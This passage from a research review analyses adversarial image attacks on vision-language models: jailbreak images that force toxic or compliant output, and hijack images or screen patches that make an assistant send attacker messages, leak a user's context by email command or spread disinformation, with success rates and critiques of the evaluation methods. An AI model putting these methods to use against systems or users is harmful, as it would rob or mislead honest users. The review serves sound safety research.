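The targets were also very short. Forcing a model to open with one to three chosen tokens is a precise kind of control, but it was enough to pass the test even if the model then apologised. Keyword tests can also inflate results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared text attacks, not image attacks, under several evaluators. Attacks in rarely used languages scored 96.0 percent by keyword matching and 2.7 percent under a stricter model judge.

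The gap is unlikely to be that large for Carlini and colleagues' images. Keyword tests for jailbreaks often count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so a confused or useless answer passes. Carlini and colleagues searched for the forbidden word itself, so a match means that the model wrote it. Rando and colleagues call substring matching a crude proxy, but its errors are predictable. By contrast, Gao (2026) tested three chat models as judges in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, and they caught between 6 and 65 percent of the harmful answers.

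The temperature of zero also matters, because a toxic first token with a probability of 0.4 then appears every time if every other token is less likely. A chatbot that samples words at random would produce the same token in about two answers out of five. Random sampling weakens the attack less than it might seem, because a malicious user could ask again. Still, the 100 percent figure should not be read as the rate for a single try on an ordinary chatbot.

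All the image models were small, and the attack needed their weights. Carlini and colleagues say it would not apply directly to much more capable production models such as GPT-4. The experiment does show that images could reliably force these models to begin a response with chosen toxic words, despite the kind of alignment training used in early 2023.

### What became of the conjecture about text

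The image results also matter for models that read only text. Each successful image attack shows that some sequence of vectors leads the language model to toxic output. Carlini and colleagues already knew that text attacks missed solutions that existed, so they conjectured that a better text attack might also make an aligned model produce harmful output. The conjecture does not strictly follow, because the harmful vector sequences might have had no counterpart in text.

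Within about a month, a new text attack supported the conjecture. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), including Carlini and Nasr, describe it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attack made Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful instructions and, in a separate test, output 88 of 100 harmful strings exactly. GBDA, one of the two attacks that had failed in June, produced none. The new attack combined ideas that already existed in similar forms, which fits the diagnosis that the earlier attacks were weak. In *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, a talk that covers both studies, Carlini (2023) concludes that aligned language models "are not adversarially aligned".

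Zou and colleagues later aimed mostly for an opening that agrees to the request, whereas the June study had aimed for a toxic word. They report that in the image attacks, targeting only the first token had often been enough. With text this was risky, because the search could find a prompt that made the model agree to something else. They therefore had the target opening repeat the request.

Carlini and colleagues also suggested in their abstract that better attacks might give the same level of control over text-only models as images gave over multimodal ones. Progress towards this has been slower. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based text attacks unreliable, while people in a competition with over 500 participants broke every defence they faced. Rando and colleagues describe optimisation over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and say the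 best attacks often come from human experts.

Automated search has improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent started from a collection of published text attacks and repeatedly designed, ran and revised new ones to make target texts as likely as possible. The study reports that the resulting algorithms outperform the best earlier ones.

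## Qi and colleagues, 2023: one image that raises toxicity across many requests

Carlini and colleagues searched for a new image for every toxic phrase and every conversation. A user would get far more from one image that worked with any request. Qi and colleagues, who posted their study shortly before Carlini and colleagues, tested whether this was possible. They optimised a single image to make a model write abuse about three groups of people, then paired it with requests not used in the search, such as requests for conspiracy theories or help with a crime. The model complied much more often than it did with an ordinary image.

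The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the study in 2024. In that version, Qi and colleagues add that OpenAI referred to their work in its safety documentation for GPT-4's image input. They say OpenAI had confirmed similar weaknesses in private tests and added protections as a result.

### Training an image on 66 sentences

The target texts were 66 derogatory sentences, of which 21 attacked one gender, 28 attacked one race and 17 attacked humanity as a whole. Qi and colleagues got them by prompting the original LLaMA, which had no safety training, and removing repeats and harmless sentences by hand. The search minimised the sum of −log p(yᵢ | x) over these sentences, where p(yᵢ | x) is the probability of sentence yᵢ given only the image x. The search therefore included no requests, which the researchers added only during testing, placing them after the finished image.

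Adding up the logarithms favours images that make all the sentences somewhat likely over images that make one of them very likely. Suppose there are only two sentences. An image that gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001 has a loss of 0.7 + 9.2 = 9.9. An image that gives each a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 + 4.6 = 9.2, which is lower, so the search would choose it. The search therefore tends to find images that raise the probability of whatever the sentences have in common.

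Qi and colleagues ran one unbounded search that started from random noise and three bounded searches that started from a photograph of a panda, with bounds of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. Even the tightest bound allows twice the change of the usual 8/255, and the loosest ruins the picture. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, later repeated the bounded attacks and measured how structurally similar the attacked image was to the original, where 1 means identical. For one model, the attacked image scored 0.60 at 16/255, 0.31 at 32/255 and 0.13 at 64/255. Qi and colleagues therefore compared an unbounded attack with bounded attacks that already change the image visibly.

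Most of the results concern MiniGPT-4. Both it and a second model, InstructBLIP, use Vicuna with its weights unchanged. The third is a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which Qi and colleagues considered the most thoroughly aligned open model of the time. LLaVA's training normally updates the language model's weights, but they kept them fixed, so further training could not have weakened the model's refusals.

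### Why narrow text might produce broad compliance

None of the 66 sentences explains how to commit a crime or makes a false medical claim. Qi and colleagues explain the wider effect by comparing their attack with prompt tuning, a way of adapting a language model without changing its weights. In prompt tuning, a developer places a short series of vectors before the user's text and optimises them on examples of the desired behaviour. Earlier research found that this can work about as well as retraining the model, and that a few examples can be enough.

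An adversarial image does much the same thing. In MiniGPT-4, the image becomes 32 vectors placed before the request, and the attacker optimises them indirectly by changing pixels. Qi and colleagues describe the 66 sentences as a few examples of a "jailbroken mode". On their account, the model generalises from these sentences as it would from examples of a harmless task, and answers other requests with the same lack of restraint.

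This is plausible, but the same training could have had narrower effects. The model might only recite the 66 sentences, or become hostile on every subject without helping with anything. If the account is right, the model will carry out harmful requests unrelated to the sentences, and its answers will fit those requests.

### Forty instructions judged by hand

To test this on MiniGPT-4, Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories: attacks on people's identity, disinformation, violence and crime, and malice towards the human race. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and read all of them. They counted an answer as a success only if it contained the requested harmful content. This is a stricter test than Carlini and colleagues' word search, but the paper does not report how often different readers agreed.

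| Input placed before the instruction | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice towards humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial image, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial image, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Adversarial image, 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Adversarial image, no bound | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
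| Adversarial text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

Every adversarial image raised the success rate in every category, but the rates were also high with an ordinary image. MiniGPT-4 already wrote the requested disinformation about half the time with an ordinary image, so the attack accounts for at most 42 percentage points of the 91% success rate with the unbounded image.

High starting rates also make the gains hard to compare. Identity attacks rose by 52 points and disinformation by 42, but disinformation had less room to rise. If the image never turned a harmful answer into a refusal, it made about 83 percent of the disinformation requests that had failed without it succeed, compared with about 71 percent for identity attacks.

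The averages also don't show how often the model complied with each instruction. A starting rate of 49 percent could mean that the model complied with every instruction about half the time, in which case a user could just keep asking. If the model instead always obeyed half the instructions and always refused the rest, the average would be the same, but the image would be much more useful.

Qi and colleagues give separate figures for two instructions, based on 100 samples each and an adversarial image made at 16/255. MiniGPT-4 refused to write hate speech against humanity 98 percent of the time with the ordinary image, but complied 83 percent of the time with the adversarial one. When asked about getting away with murdering a spouse, it refused 70 percent of the time with the ordinary image and complied 78 percent of the time with the adversarial one.

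### Toxic continuations and a high baseline

The second test used 1,225 prompts from the "challenging" subset of *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which researchers use to provoke toxic text. Qi and colleagues paired each prompt with an image, had the model continue the prompt, and scored the result with Perspective API and Detoxify. Each classifier rates six attributes, and an output counted as toxic if any attribute scored above 0.5. They repeated the test three times.

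Perspective scored 34.8 percent of MiniGPT-4's outputs as toxic with an ordinary image, 67.2 percent with the image made at 64/255 and 66.0 percent with the unbounded image. The attack roughly doubled a rate that was already high.

Qi and colleagues do not explain the high baseline, but their other results narrow down the causes. The prompts are partly responsible, since they are meant to draw out abuse and ask for a continuation rather than make a request that the model would recognise as harmful. But LLaVA, given the same prompts and an ordinary image, produced toxic text only 9.2 percent of the time. The conversation format doesn't seem to explain the difference either. MiniGPT-4 wraps its input in a chat format and InstructBLIP does not, yet InstructBLIP's baseline was 34.2 percent. Both models use Vicuna, which was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, without the reinforcement learning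 from human feedback that LLaMA-2-Chat received. Weaker alignment is the most likely reason for most of the gap.

Detoxify classified 29.1 percent of MiniGPT-4's outputs as toxic with the ordinary image and 61.0 percent with the unbounded one, each about five points below Perspective's figure. Qi and colleagues remark that Perspective generally flags more text. Much of the difference arises because Perspective rates sexually explicit text, while Detoxify has a category for insults instead. The two differ by only one to three points for MiniGPT-4 on the general attribute that both call "toxicity". They differ more on narrower attributes, such as identity attacks, which Perspective flagged in 17.4 percent of outputs for the unbounded image and Detoxify in 10.2 percent.

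Detoxify is sometimes the stricter of the two classifiers. For InstructBLIP with an ordinary image, it flagged 36.4 percent of outputs, against 34.2 percent for Perspective. In Mia and Amini's repetition on MiniGPT-4, the choice of classifier changed which bound appeared more effective. Perspective flagged 54.2 percent of outputs with the 64/255 image and 48.5 percent with the 16/255 image, while Detoxify flagged 50.5 percent and 51.4 percent respectively.

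Their baseline on Perspective was also lower, at 28.0 percent instead of 34.8. Some of this drop may come from changes to Perspective, since Detoxify's baseline fell by less than two points. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that rescoring the same texts lowered one recently published method's average worst-case score from 33.2 to 23.6 percent.

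### How far the effect spread

The attacked model did more than recite the 66 sentences. Qi and colleagues found that it abused groups the sentences don't mention, including religious minorities and people with disabilities, and that its answers about crime and disinformation addressed the instructions it was given.

They then tried 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers from another model. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 9.4 percent of MiniGPT-4's answers with an ordinary image and 23.2 percent with the unbounded one. Two other automatic judges also recorded clear overall increases. Answers flagged for self-harm, a topic unrelated to the 66 sentences, rose from none to 0.7 percent, which is only about seven answers.

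The increase varied by type of toxicity, however. On the toxic continuations, the unbounded image raised identity attacks from 2.7 to 17.4 percent of outputs and profanity from 25.1 to 43.3 percent, but sexually explicit text only from 12.2 to 14.6 percent. The effect was strongest where the outputs resembled the training sentences, as one would expect if the model had partly learned their subject and tone as well as a general tendency to comply.

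The study also lacks a plain-noise control. Qi and colleagues compared the unbounded image, which began as noise, only with an ordinary picture, so strange input alone might have weakened the model's refusals. Their transfer experiments make this less likely, since an unbounded image made for LLaVA left MiniGPT-4's toxicity at 31.5 percent, slightly below the baseline.

The other missing control is an image optimised on 66 harmless sentences. Retraining a model can weaken its refusals even when the examples are harmless. If optimising an image works like retraining, this control image might have some of the same effect. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the broad compliance came from the hateful content and how much from pushing the model away from the inputs on which it had learned to refuse.

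### The same objective with text

Qi and colleagues also ran the search with 32 tokens of text in place of the image, and did not require the text to make sense. The text search used 12 times as much computation, but its loss stayed above that of even the 16/255 image.

The text and image attacks differed less consistently in results than in loss. On the toxic continuations, the adversarial text reached 54.8 percent, about the same as the 16/255 image (53.6 percent). In the hand-judged test, the text did better than that image on disinformation, at 68.9 percent against 58.9 percent. But it lowered the success rate for violence and crime to 24.0 percent, less than half the rate with an ordinary image and no attack.

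Qi and colleagues do not explain this fall. The text may have made the model rant instead of answering, which would count as a failure when the instruction asked for a plan. Whatever the cause, the fall is hard to explain with a simple version of the prompt-tuning account. Two attacks trained on the same 66 sentences had opposite effects on requests about crime, so the sentences alone do not determine how the model generalises.

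The comparison also depends on the search method. Qi and colleagues used one established algorithm for text and warned that a better one might narrow the gap. Zou and colleagues published a much stronger text attack about a month later. The 12-fold difference therefore applies to the algorithm Qi and colleagues used, not to text attacks in general.

### A more strongly aligned model

Of the three models, LLaVA was the hardest test, because its language model had received the most safety training. The table gives the share of each model's continuations that Perspective rated as toxic. The ± figures are standard deviations over the three repetitions.

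| Image | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.8% ± 1.6 | 34.2% ± 0.5 | 9.2% ± 0.3 |
| 16/255 | 53.6% ± 1.0 | 61.3% ± 4.9 | 30.3% ± 2.8 |
| 32/255 | 59.4% ± 1.4 | 60.2% ± 3.3 | 52.3% ± 3.4 |
| 64/255 | 67.2% ± 0.2 | 59.9% ± 4.1 | 51.5% ± 4.6 |
| No bound | 66.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% ± 4.0 | 50.6% ± 0.8 |

LLaVA's toxicity rose from 9.2 to 52.3 percent with the 32/255 image, the largest increase of the three. As measured by Detoxify, it rose from 6.4 to 39.7 percent. Training that had worked well with ordinary pictures protected much less against an optimised one.

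The training kept some of its value under attack. LLaVA's worst result was still less toxic than the worst results of the other two models, and at 16/255 LLaVA produced about half as much toxic text as InstructBLIP. Going from 16/255 to 32/255 added 22 points for LLaVA and nothing for InstructBLIP. This would make sense if better alignment forced the attacker to change the picture more, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three models that differ in many other ways.

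Qi and colleagues did not repeat the hand-judged test on LLaVA, the best-aligned model. Their result for LLaVA therefore concerns toxic continuations and does not show how readily the model would have carried out explicit requests for disinformation or help with a crime.

### What removing the bound bought

In the hand-judged test, removing the bound seems to have made the attack more effective for some requests but not others. The unbounded image did better than the 64/255 image on disinformation and malice towards humanity, and about the same on identity attacks. It did worse than the 32/255 image on violence and malice towards humanity. Whether these differences are meaningful depends on how many answers each percentage is based on.

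Qi and colleagues do not report how many instructions are in each category, but their percentages strongly suggest the numbers. With ten answers per instruction, the percentages are consistent with 13 instructions on identity attacks, 9 on disinformation, 15 on violence and crime and 3 on malice towards humanity, which add up to 40. Only the 50.1 percent baseline for violence does not quite match a whole number of answers.

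The standard error of a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each based on n independent answers, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than two standard errors. For disinformation, the rates were 84.4 percent at 64/255 and 91.1 percent without a bound, with 90 answers each. The standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, so the 6.7-point difference is within the two-standard-error margin of about 10 points. The next table repeats this calculation for every category.

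| Category | Answers per image | Gain from no bound over 64/255 | Gain from no bound over 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 130 | 0.8 points (margin 10) | 17.0 points (margin 11) |
| Disinformation | 90 | 6.7 points (margin 10) | 32.2 points (margin 12) |
| Violence and crime | 150 | 2.7 points (margin 9) | 4.0 points (margin 9) |
| Malice towards humanity | 30 | 10.0 points (margin 25) | 13.3 points (margin 25) |

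None of the unbounded image's gains over the 64/255 image exceeds its margin of error. Compared with the 16/255 image, the unbounded image was clearly better at producing identity attacks and disinformation. The 20-point fall in malice towards humanity between 32/255 and 64/255 is a difference of only six answers out of 30. The margins are probably too narrow for predicting results on new instructions, because ten answers to the same instruction tend to resemble one another.

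The results are less noisy when the categories are pooled. The overall success rate was about 40 percent with the ordinary image, 67 percent at 16/255, 78 percent at 32/255, 79 percent at 64/255 and 82 percent without a bound. Most of the increase came with the tightest bound, and the difference between 64/255 and no bound is again within the margin of error.

The toxic continuations supply many more answers, 3,675 per image over the three repetitions. The 1.2-point difference between MiniGPT-4's results at 64/255 and without a bound is still too small to rule out chance. The difference in profanity, 49.6 percent at 64/255 against 43.3 percent without a bound, is too large to be explained by chance in the sampling of answers, so the 64/255 image did make the model swear more than the unbounded one. But this result applies only to these two images, because Qi and colleagues seem to have made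 one image for each bound, and a second search under the same bound might have produced an image with a different effect.

Later repetitions suggest that such variation is large. Mia and Amini's image for MiniGPT-4 at 64/255 produced 54.2 percent toxic outputs on Perspective, 13 points below Qi and colleagues' figure. The gap was 11 points on Detoxify, so changes to Perspective cannot be the main reason. Mia and Amini used a newer version of Vicuna, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a gap this large between two attempts at the same attack makes a difference of one or two points between bounds look unimportant.

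The ranking of the bounds by effectiveness also changes from test to test. On the 1,000 provocative prompts, all three automatic judges rated the 32/255 image most effective, ahead of the 64/255 and unbounded images. For InstructBLIP, the unbounded image was the least effective adversarial image, although the results of the three repetitions vary too much to be sure. They differ by up to 4.9 points, more than random sampling of 1,225 answers would normally produce, and the paper does not report what else varied.

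A bound cannot help an attacker, so the cases where the unbounded image did worse must come from an incomplete search or from the mismatch between loss and toxicity. The unbounded search also started from noise and the bounded ones from a panda, so the experiment changed the starting picture and the permitted set of images at the same time.

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, report the only other comparison here that includes an unbounded attack. Their method needs no gradients. Removing the bound of 64/255 raised toxicity by about seven points on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, but not on LLaVA. This is weak evidence that removing the bound helps. Their baselines match those of Qi and colleagues to the decimal, so they probably reused these figures rather than remeasuring them, and some of their other numbers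 conflict. In one series of their runs, the toxicity rate varied between 36 and 54 percent depending on when the search stopped, a much larger difference than the seven-point increase.

A better search method may help the attacker more than a looser bound. Mia and Amini also tried a method that discourages large changes to the picture but sets no fixed limit on how much any pixel can change. On MiniGPT-4, 66.4 percent of its outputs were toxic, compared with 57.1 percent for the best of their bounded attacks. On the model for which they measured visible damage, the figures were 69.2 and 64.0 percent, and the method's image kept more of the original structure than the images made with bounds of 32/255 and 64/255.

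## Bailey and colleagues, 2023: one method under different limits on the image

Qi and colleagues compared several limits on the image, but only for a user who wants abusive output. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied one search method to four aims and repeated it under several limits. Three of the aims suit a third party who attacks an honest user, and the fourth is a jailbreak. With no limit, the method achieved the third party's aims at least as well as it did under any limit, but its jailbreak image worked much worse than those made under moderate limits. The work first appeared in 2023, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published it in July 2024.

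### Matching a behaviour over many inputs

In this method, a behaviour is a rule that assigns an output to every text input, such as "always reply with this sentence". Behaviour matching searches for a single image that makes the model follow the rule whatever the user types:

x* = the image x that minimises Σ_c L(M(x, c), B(c))

Here c is a text input from a training set, B(c) is the output the rule assigns to it, and M(x, c) denotes the model's token probabilities when it receives x and c together. As before, the loss L is low when the model gives a high probability to the target text, which here is B(c).

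Carlini and colleagues had optimised each image for one conversation, and Qi and colleagues had optimised theirs without any requests. Behaviour matching instead adds up the loss over many inputs, which favours images that also work on inputs outside the training set. For most aims, Bailey and colleagues trained on 52,000 everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and set aside 1,000 others for testing.

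An attacker may want a behaviour that is hard to write out as examples but easy to state in a typed prompt, such as answering every question as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. For these cases, Bailey and colleagues used a variant they call prompt matching. They gave the model the prompt, recorded its token probabilities on thousands of inputs, and then searched for an image that produced the same probabilities without the prompt.

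Suppose the prompt makes the model give "Rome" a probability of 0.7 and "Paris" 0.3. An image that leads to 0.1 and 0.9 has a loss of 0.7 × 2.30 + 0.3 × 0.11, or about 1.64. An image that reproduces 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible. Probabilities carry more information than finished answers here, because the answers to most questions, such as what the capital of the United States is, don't depend on where the tower is. On those questions, the prompt changes the probabilities slightly but leaves the answer the same.

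### Who wants which output

Bailey and colleagues have in mind a personal assistant that reads its user's private data, browses the web and acts by writing commands for other software. In a forum post about *Image Hijacks*, they point out that whoever controls such a model's text also controls its actions. They tested three attacks on the assistant's user:

- **Fixed message.** The model answers every request with the same sentence, which sends the user to the attacker's website. An attempt counted only if the output matched the sentence exactly.
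- **Leaked context.** The model copies the user's text into a command that emails it to the attacker. The command had to be valid and contain the whole text.
- **Disinformation.** The model answers as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The researchers asked 20 questions and judged the answers by hand.

All three attacks would come from a malicious third party, since they mislead or rob the user, whereas the jailbreak would come from a malicious user. The ideal target for each harmful request would be the answer that the language model gave before its safety training. An attacker may not have that earlier version, so Bailey and colleagues instead used a sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it. They took the requests and target sentences from AdvBench, a set that Zou and colleagues had published with their text attack. Bailey and colleagues read the answers to 100 test requests and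 counted those that made a "reasonable" effort to do what was asked.

Bailey and colleagues call the unconstrained case the most relevant one for jailbreaks because they assume the attacker is a user with full control over the model's inputs. They still ran the jailbreak under bounds, following the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, but did not try it with patches.

### What each limit stands for

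A bound on changes to the image represents an attacker who can alter every pixel but needs the image to look harmless, for example to trick a person into passing it on to an assistant.

A third party may control only part of the image given to the model. For example, if an assistant reads screenshots, someone who places a picture on a web page controls one rectangle of the screen. Bailey and colleagues represent this with a fixed patch, a square at a known position. Its pixels may take any value. With a moving patch, the attacker does not know where the square will appear, so the search places it at random positions to find an image that works in any of them.

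For the fixed message, a fixed patch of 60 × 60 pixels, about 7 percent of the image, succeeded 95 percent of the time. A moving patch needed 160 × 160 pixels, about half the image, to reach 98 percent. Leaking the context was harder. A 60-pixel fixed patch succeeded 4 percent of the time and a 100-pixel fixed patch succeeded 92 percent of the time, while the largest moving patch, which covered about 80 percent of the image, reached only 36 percent.

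The moving patches also looked different, with words from the target sentence, a downward arrow and something like the Windows logo visible in them. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a patch without a fixed position cannot exploit quirks tied to one location, so the search finds features that the model recognises anywhere. The moving patches were also the most robust to added noise and compression in brief tests.

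Later studies tested patches on agents that operate a computer. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) limited both the patch's area, to about a seventh of the screen, and the size of the changes within it, so that the picture still looked ordinary. Patches optimised for one screenshot never worked on another. Those optimised over many requests and screenshots triggered the attacker's commands in 75 to 90 percent of attempts on new ones, with the model sampling its words at random. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on live web pages in 600 cases. The success rate was 84.5 percent on the highest of its three measures but 20.3 percent end to end, so a patch can influence an agent much more often than it completes an attack.

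A reader of the forum post remarked that people who doubt the relevance of such research tend to question its threat model. The patches partly address that doubt when the attacker is a third party, because they replace an arbitrary pixel bound with a limit that a real attacker might face. The attacker still needs the model's weights, though, and the images that Bailey and colleagues tried on a model that wasn't used to find them all failed.

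### Results on LLaVA

The main experiments used a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. The table leaves out the patches.

| Limit on the change | Fixed message | Leaked context | Disinformation | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% | 92% |
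| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% | 92% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% | 64% |
| Adversarial text | 13.5% | 0% | not tested | 82% |

Images altered within a bound of 8/255 raised LLaVA's jailbreak rate from 4 to 92 percent. The low baseline makes the effect clearer than in Qi and colleagues' hand-judged test, where MiniGPT-4 already complied with 20 to 50 percent of requests. Qi and colleagues had not run that test on LLaVA, so this result also shows that an image can make a more thoroughly aligned model attempt explicit harmful requests.

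However, the test requests resembled the training requests. Both sets came from AdvBench, where 24 of the 520 prompts ask for instructions for making a bomb, according to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The 92 percent therefore measures success on new requests similar to those used in training.

Bailey and colleagues say the jailbreak rate rose under every bound they tested, but with 100 requests per image, the gains at 1/255 and 2/255 are too small to rule out chance. The clear increase comes between 2/255 and 4/255, where the fixed message also goes from never working to working 94 percent of the time.

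The disinformation attack needed far larger changes to the image. It succeeded on 5 percent of questions (1 of 20) at a limit of 8/255 and on 70 percent at 64/255. When it worked, it also changed the model's answers about related facts, and the model named the Tiber as the river beside the tower. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made images that slant a model's answers about a picture, and they also found smaller changes less effective.

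The paper's abstract reports success rates above 80 percent for all four attack types and describes the changes to the image as small. These claims cannot both be true for disinformation, which passed 80 percent only when the changes had no limit. No row of the table has all four attack types above 80 percent.

The starting picture seems to matter less than the bound. Most searches began from a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. When Bailey and colleagues repeated the context leak from five random photographs at a bound of 32/255, with a different template for each, success averaged 90 percent and varied little.

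### Why a freer search made a worse jailbreak

The jailbreak's success rate fell from 90 percent with a limit of 32/255 to 64 percent with no limit. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 11 points, by the calculation applied earlier to Qi and colleagues' results, so the unconstrained image really was less effective.

Bailey and colleagues suspect that the search overfitted to its proxy, the target sentence in which the model agrees to the request. The attacker wants the model to write that sentence and then explain how to commit the crime, but a reply that stops after the sentence matches the target more exactly. The researchers saw such replies in the failed cases and report that they became common late in the search. On this account, a bound helped because it kept the search from matching the proxy too closely, so the model still continued past the target sentence.

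The other columns support this explanation. In the fixed-message attack, the attacker wants exactly the target sentence, so a closer match can only help. The same is true of the leaked context and nearly true of disinformation. All three attacks did best, or tied for best, with no limit on the image. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also found, on newer models, that larger bounds generally raised success when the attacker wanted the model to describe one picture as another. Phi-3.5-Vision was the exception, with success near 2 percent at every bound.

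Research on text attacks has found the same mismatch. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 attacks on four language models with a similar target and labelled the answers by hand. Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer outright refusals, but over 80 percent still failed because the models gave incomplete or off-topic answers instead. Failures remained common even when the researchers inserted the target sentence themselves instead of searching for an attack that produced it. Choosing better target openings raised success on Llama-3 from about 15 percent to at least 70 percent.

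A badly chosen target can produce stranger results. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes an attack optimised to make a list of standard refusal phrases unlikely. The attack met this target, but LLaMA-2 still refused by using Shakespearean English instead of the listed phrases.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, show how much the target matters for images. They attacked Meta's Chameleon model using unrestricted images. When the target was only the word "Sure", 18.8 percent of requests succeeded, compared with 70.0 percent when the target also restated the request. Bailey and colleagues got their 64 percent with this better kind of target, which was a reasonable choice but still allowed empty answers.

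This explanation remains a hypothesis, because Bailey and colleagues do not report how many of the 36 failures were empty agreements, or how the same image scored at earlier stages of the search. The success rate of the context-leaking attack also fell, from 80 percent at 4/255 to 73 percent at 8/255, even though that attack was not optimized for a proxy. If that test used all 1,000 held-out instructions, the drop is too large to be due to chance, so the search sometimes did worse under a looser limit for reasons other than a proxy target.

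The way they chose the final image may have contributed. They picked the version that did best on 25 validation requests, as judged by GPT-3.5, and read the answers themselves only in the final test. If GPT-3.5 counted empty agreement as success, an overfitted image would have passed. Souly and colleagues, whose co-authors include Scott Emmons of *Image Hijacks*, compared automatic judges with human ratings on 1,361 answers to text attacks. A simple check for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own scoring rule gives zero to a reply that agrees but contains nothing specific or convincing. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) again found that scoring answers by separate criteria matched human ratings better than giving one overall verdict.

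The drop probably shows only because people judged the replies by hand. A check for refusals would have counted "Sure, here is how" as a success, and the unconstrained image might have scored highest.

### What is allowed and what the search finds

Let S(x) be the share of the 100 test requests on which image x succeeds. Every image within 8/255 of the original is also a valid image, so

highest S(x) over all images ≥ highest S(x) within 8/255 ≥ 92%

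The last step holds because the researchers found an image within that bound that scored 92 percent, and an unconstrained user can submit the same image. The 64 percent is the score of one image, which the search chose for its low loss on the proxy, and is not an upper limit on what the user can achieve. Carlini and colleagues say in their 2019 guide that an attack whose success falls as the permitted change grows "is likely flawed". The fall is therefore evidence about the attack and gives no reason to think that LLaVA resists unbounded images better than bounded ones.

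The user can also try several images. The guide recommends scoring each example by whether any of the attacks breaks it, instead of averaging each attack separately. Applied here, a request would count as vulnerable if at least one of the images worked on it. That share is at least 92 percent, and probably higher unless every image failed on the same requests. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), a later study whose authors include Bailey and Emmons, found that an optimised image always jailbroke the model it was made for.

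The distinction also affects the comparison with text. Bailey and colleagues ran Zou and colleagues' attack with 32 free tokens, the number they say the image occupied, and concluded that attacks through images are stronger. For the fixed message, part of the gap comes from the strict test, because most of the text attack's outputs contained the right sentence followed by stray words. On average, about 12 single-character edits would have corrected them.

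For jailbreaks, the text attack succeeded 82 percent of the time, 18 points more than the unconstrained image and 10 points less than the best bounded images. The 10-point gap is barely more than chance could produce. The researchers noticed less overfitting with text. A user choosing between the two would compare the best image with the best text, and on these figures the image has at most a modest lead. In the Chameleon experiments, images and text were also close when the attacker optimised a new input for each request, at about 70 and 64 percent. The image had a clear advantage only when one input had to serve many requests, at 72.5 percent against 50.0.

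## Schlarmann and Hein, 2023 and 2026: manipulated images that target honest users

Bailey and colleagues tested attacks on an assistant's user under the same range of limits on image changes as their jailbreak. Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein, of the University of Tübingen, studied only attacks in which the user is the victim, and chose limits that suited those attacks. In 2023 they changed each colour value of a photograph by at most one step, and often got a model to caption it with a sentence they chose. In 2026 they made images that let a chatbot answer normally until the user asked about a particular subject, such as which stock to buy. In many cases the chatbot then recommended what the attacker wanted.

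### A bound for pictures that people will look at

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, distinguish their work from the two toxicity studies of that summer by who is harmed. Qi and colleagues had allowed changes of 16/255 or more, and Carlini and colleagues had set no bound. Schlarmann and Hein consider such attacks particularly viable for malicious users. In their own scenario, an attacker publishes a manipulated image, and an honest user later gives it to a model. The user believes the answer because the model is usually reliable and the image looks normal.

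Schlarmann and Hein therefore limited the change to 1/255 or 4/255. They call both sizes hardly visible, especially the smaller one, and support this with example pictures instead of a test on people. Few readers will want more proof for changes of 1/255.

The attacker can make visible changes, because nobody compares a planted picture with its original. The picture only has to be "non-suspicious", in Gilmer and colleagues' terms. A grainy photograph or a picture made from scratch might work if it resembles something people share. A tight bound on the change is still convenient for a study, because researchers don't need a panel of judges to confirm that each picture looks normal.

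### False captions from OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an open reimplementation of DeepMind's Flamingo model. The version they used had nine billion parameters and combined a CLIP image encoder with the language model MPT-7B. Extra layers inside the language model bring in the image features, whereas LLaVA places visual tokens in the prompt. The attacker had access to the model's weights.

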